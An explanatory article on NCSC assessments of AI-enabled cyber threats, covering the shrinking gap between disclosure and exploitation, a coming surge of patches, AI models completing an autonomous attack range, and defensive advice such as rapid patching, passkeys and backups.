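Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders. He argues that an attacker can easily tell when an exploit has worked, which suits an automated agent. A defender may have no clear sign of success, and a mistaken change can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it. An October-style operator can let agents fail eleven times out of twelve, but a hospital can't accept that failure rate if each failure breaks a computer.

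Chismon's argument applies most strongly to changes on live systems. A programmer can test a repair on a separate copy, where mistakes do little harm, and lower-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports need less caution. Defenders should therefore gain most when they can fix their own code and test it before anyone uses it, and least when they depend on an old product that they can't repair, test or turn off.

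### How slow patching can reverse the gain

Releasing a patch can draw attackers' attention to a flaw before everyone has installed the fix. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) said the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to produce a working exploit after a flaw became public, and a company needed 30 days to install the patch, so the company was exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 25, both have become faster, but the company is now exposed for 24 days. It would avoid this exposure if it could install the patch within a few hours.

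Finding more flaws can make the problem worse. If software makers release 40 relevant patches a month and a company can install 50, it keeps up. If AI helps the makers find five times as many flaws, they release 200 patches and the company falls another 150 behind each month. A company that installs every patch quickly becomes safer, but a slow one may become easier to attack, because attackers now have a public list of flaws that were already there. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the NCSC tells organisations to get ready for such a surge as software makers work through decades of neglected problems.

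The 2025 assessment predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. This has held up better than some of the assessment's other predictions. The assessment also said AI would give novice criminals some uplift, but "from a low base" and mainly for gathering information and disrupting services. It described fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely by 2027 and predicted that skilled people would still have to be involved. Models have since completed AISI's Zero Energy range without human help, though the range had no security team to stop them.

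The NCSC responded to that result in December 2026 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in AI changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the details. The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its security standards. It doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably get into any well-protected organisation, and it thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027 and says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

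The NCSC acknowledges that none of its advice is new. It tells organisations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)" and to monitor them continuously. Patching that quickly will be difficult for a company that has to test each update first. But the NCSC also recommends steps that reduce the need for patching, such as disconnecting systems that don't need to be online and removing software that its maker no longer supports. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a login stored on a person's device, protect against stolen passwords, and tested backups help a company recover if an attacker gets in anyway.

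Many of these steps require less expertise than finding a zero-day, and a chatbot can help a small firm work out which apply to it. But AI can't supply a patch for an old product whose maker has closed, and it can't give an owner permission to shut down a machine the business relies on. If an internet-facing system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, the NCSC advises planning to replace or remove it, and assuming until then that somebody may already have broken in.
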